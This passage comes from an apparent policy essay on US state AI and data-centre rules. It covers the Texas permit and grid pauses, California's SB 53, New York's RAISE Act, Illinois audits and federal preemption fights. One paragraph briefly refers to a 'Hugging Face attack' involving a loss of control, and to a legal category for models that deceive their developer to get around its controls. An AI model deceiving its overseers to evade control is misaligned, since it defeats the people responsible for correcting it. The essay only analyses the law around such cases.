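### The Texas pauses

Statewide restrictions are harder for developers to avoid than a town's. In August the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, paused approvals of large new data-centre connections until it finished an audit. Its report was due by 10 December, and the state's utility regulator was to meet a week later. In September the state's environmental regulator also stopped issuing permits for data centres, on the orders of Governor Greg Abbott. A developer could avoid the grid pause by generating its own electricity, but the permit pause applied whether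 or not a project was waiting for a grid connection.

Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November. Two weeks later, at his request, the environmental regulator resumed reviewing permits, while the grid pause continued. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium from 19 January until the legislature passes protections. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimates that a pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 gigawatts of capacity, twice what SemiAnalysis attributed to all local moratoriums in the country. Rystad still expects most of the delayed capacity to be running by the end of 2030.

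The Texas permit pause shows how much a governor can do alone. Abbott imposed it without a legislative vote and ended it after he had lost the election, when voters could no longer hold him to account. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York also bypassed her legislature to impose a pause that she can revoke. A pause passed by a legislature would have taken longer but been harder for one person to undo.

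Rystad expects stricter terms for connecting to the grid to have a more lasting effect than pauses. Virginia will require data centres that sign contracts from January to commit for 14 years and provide security of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or $150 million for a 100-megawatt project. Such terms discourage companies from reserving electricity they may never use, and address voters' complaint about bills more directly than a ban does.

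### What states require of developers

California's SB 53 applies to a company because of the models it trains, so a developer that does business in the state can't escape the law by moving its data centre to Nevada. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law.

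Both laws mainly target developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. These companies must report serious incidents to the state and publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
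|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time allowed to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Main office involved | Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

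Illinois's SB 315 goes further by adding independent audits. Under a disclosure law, the company describes itself. California can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework, but someone has to notice the breach first, and an outside auditor is more likely to do so than a member of the public reading the company's website.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. Even the smallest developer that SB 53 treats as large takes in $1 million in about eighteen hours. Neither California nor New York gives an official the power to stop a training run or a release. In the Hugging Face attack, these laws would at most have informed the public, and they might not have done even that. California counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The attack might qualify under another category, which covers models that deceive their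 developer to get around its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, but lawyers could dispute that.

### From a moratorium to a bargain

Preemption means that a higher government's law displaces lower governments' laws on the same subject. California has already preempted its own cities through SB 53, which bars them from making rules about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risks. The national dispute is over whether Congress should preempt California's laws.

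The first serious attempt to block state and local AI rules was in 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing almost all of them. Supporters in the Senate cut the ban to five years and tied it to federal money for broadband, but the Senate then removed it by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt, in that year's defence bill, also failed. *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, from the Institute for Law & AI, stresses that the first proposal would have abolished most state regulation of AI and put nothing in its place.

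On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some of their federal broadband money. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the order works through lawsuits and financial pressure. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety and most of those on data centres. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development but let them decide where data centres are built.

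The latest proposals, OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's draft bill, offer federal rules in exchange for displacing state ones. Anthropic's draft would replace state rules, including the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois measures, with one federal version.

### A single market or fifty experiments

Supporters of preemption argue that a developer releases the same model in every state and should not have to satisfy fifty legislatures. The burden seems light for now. A company that must report an incident within 15 days in one state and 72 hours in another can send both reports within 72 hours. LawAI found that the state laws in force in late 2025 placed no significant burden on developers. The burden would become serious if one state required something that another forbade, or if states began to require separate tests of every model.

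Supporters of a federal rule also have a democratic argument, though they use it less often. If developers follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere, California's legislature in effect makes rules for Texans. Texans may welcome the extra safety or suffer from delays, but they cannot vote that legislature out.

The national-security argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. A state has no intelligence agency to tell it which hacking skills are most dangerous, and testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon may require classified knowledge. Supporters also worry that state rules could slow American developers and help China. But publishing a safety framework takes little time, and a federal agency could run the tests that need classified knowledge while states continued to require public reports.

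Defenders of state laws reply that states can try different rules and learn from the results. LawAI shows that the United States divided authority over earlier technologies gradually. Towns were the main regulators of electricity at first, states began to take over in 1907, and in 1935 Congress put a federal agency in charge of regulating wholesale trade between states. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it overrode state laws on fares, routes and services but left airport zoning alone. Nobody could have worked out a sensible division a few years after the aeroplane was invented, because modern airports did not exist.

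The argument that states can experiment is weaker for frontier AI if developers apply the strictest state's rules to the whole country, because there will be few differences between states to compare. States can still experiment with how they receive reports and whether anyone acts on them. Their better argument is that they have acted while Congress has not, and a state law that covers the country imperfectly may be preferable to no federal law.

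LawAI accepts that the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier AI, because so much of the business crosses state lines. It proposes that Congress override state laws only to the extent that new federal rules address the same issues. Anthropic's draft comes much closer to this than the 2025 moratorium did, since it would replace state requirements for audits and incident reports with federal ones, which may or may not be as good.

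Which laws survived preemption would also depend on the wording of any exceptions. Preemption bills often exempt "generally applicable" laws, roughly those that do not single out AI, but LawAI finds little agreement on which laws qualify. SB 53 probably would not. Courts could disagree about Tennessee's law against copying a musician's voice by any technical means, which legislators passed because of AI but which also covers other technologies. Grove City's rule might be safer from preemption than a ban on data centres, because it applies to any sufficiently large development.

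The timing of a federal law that overrides state laws could do as much damage as its scope. If Congress displaced state laws on the day it created a federal evaluator, there might be nobody checking developers until the evaluator had hired its staff. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until the evaluator had completed its first reviews.
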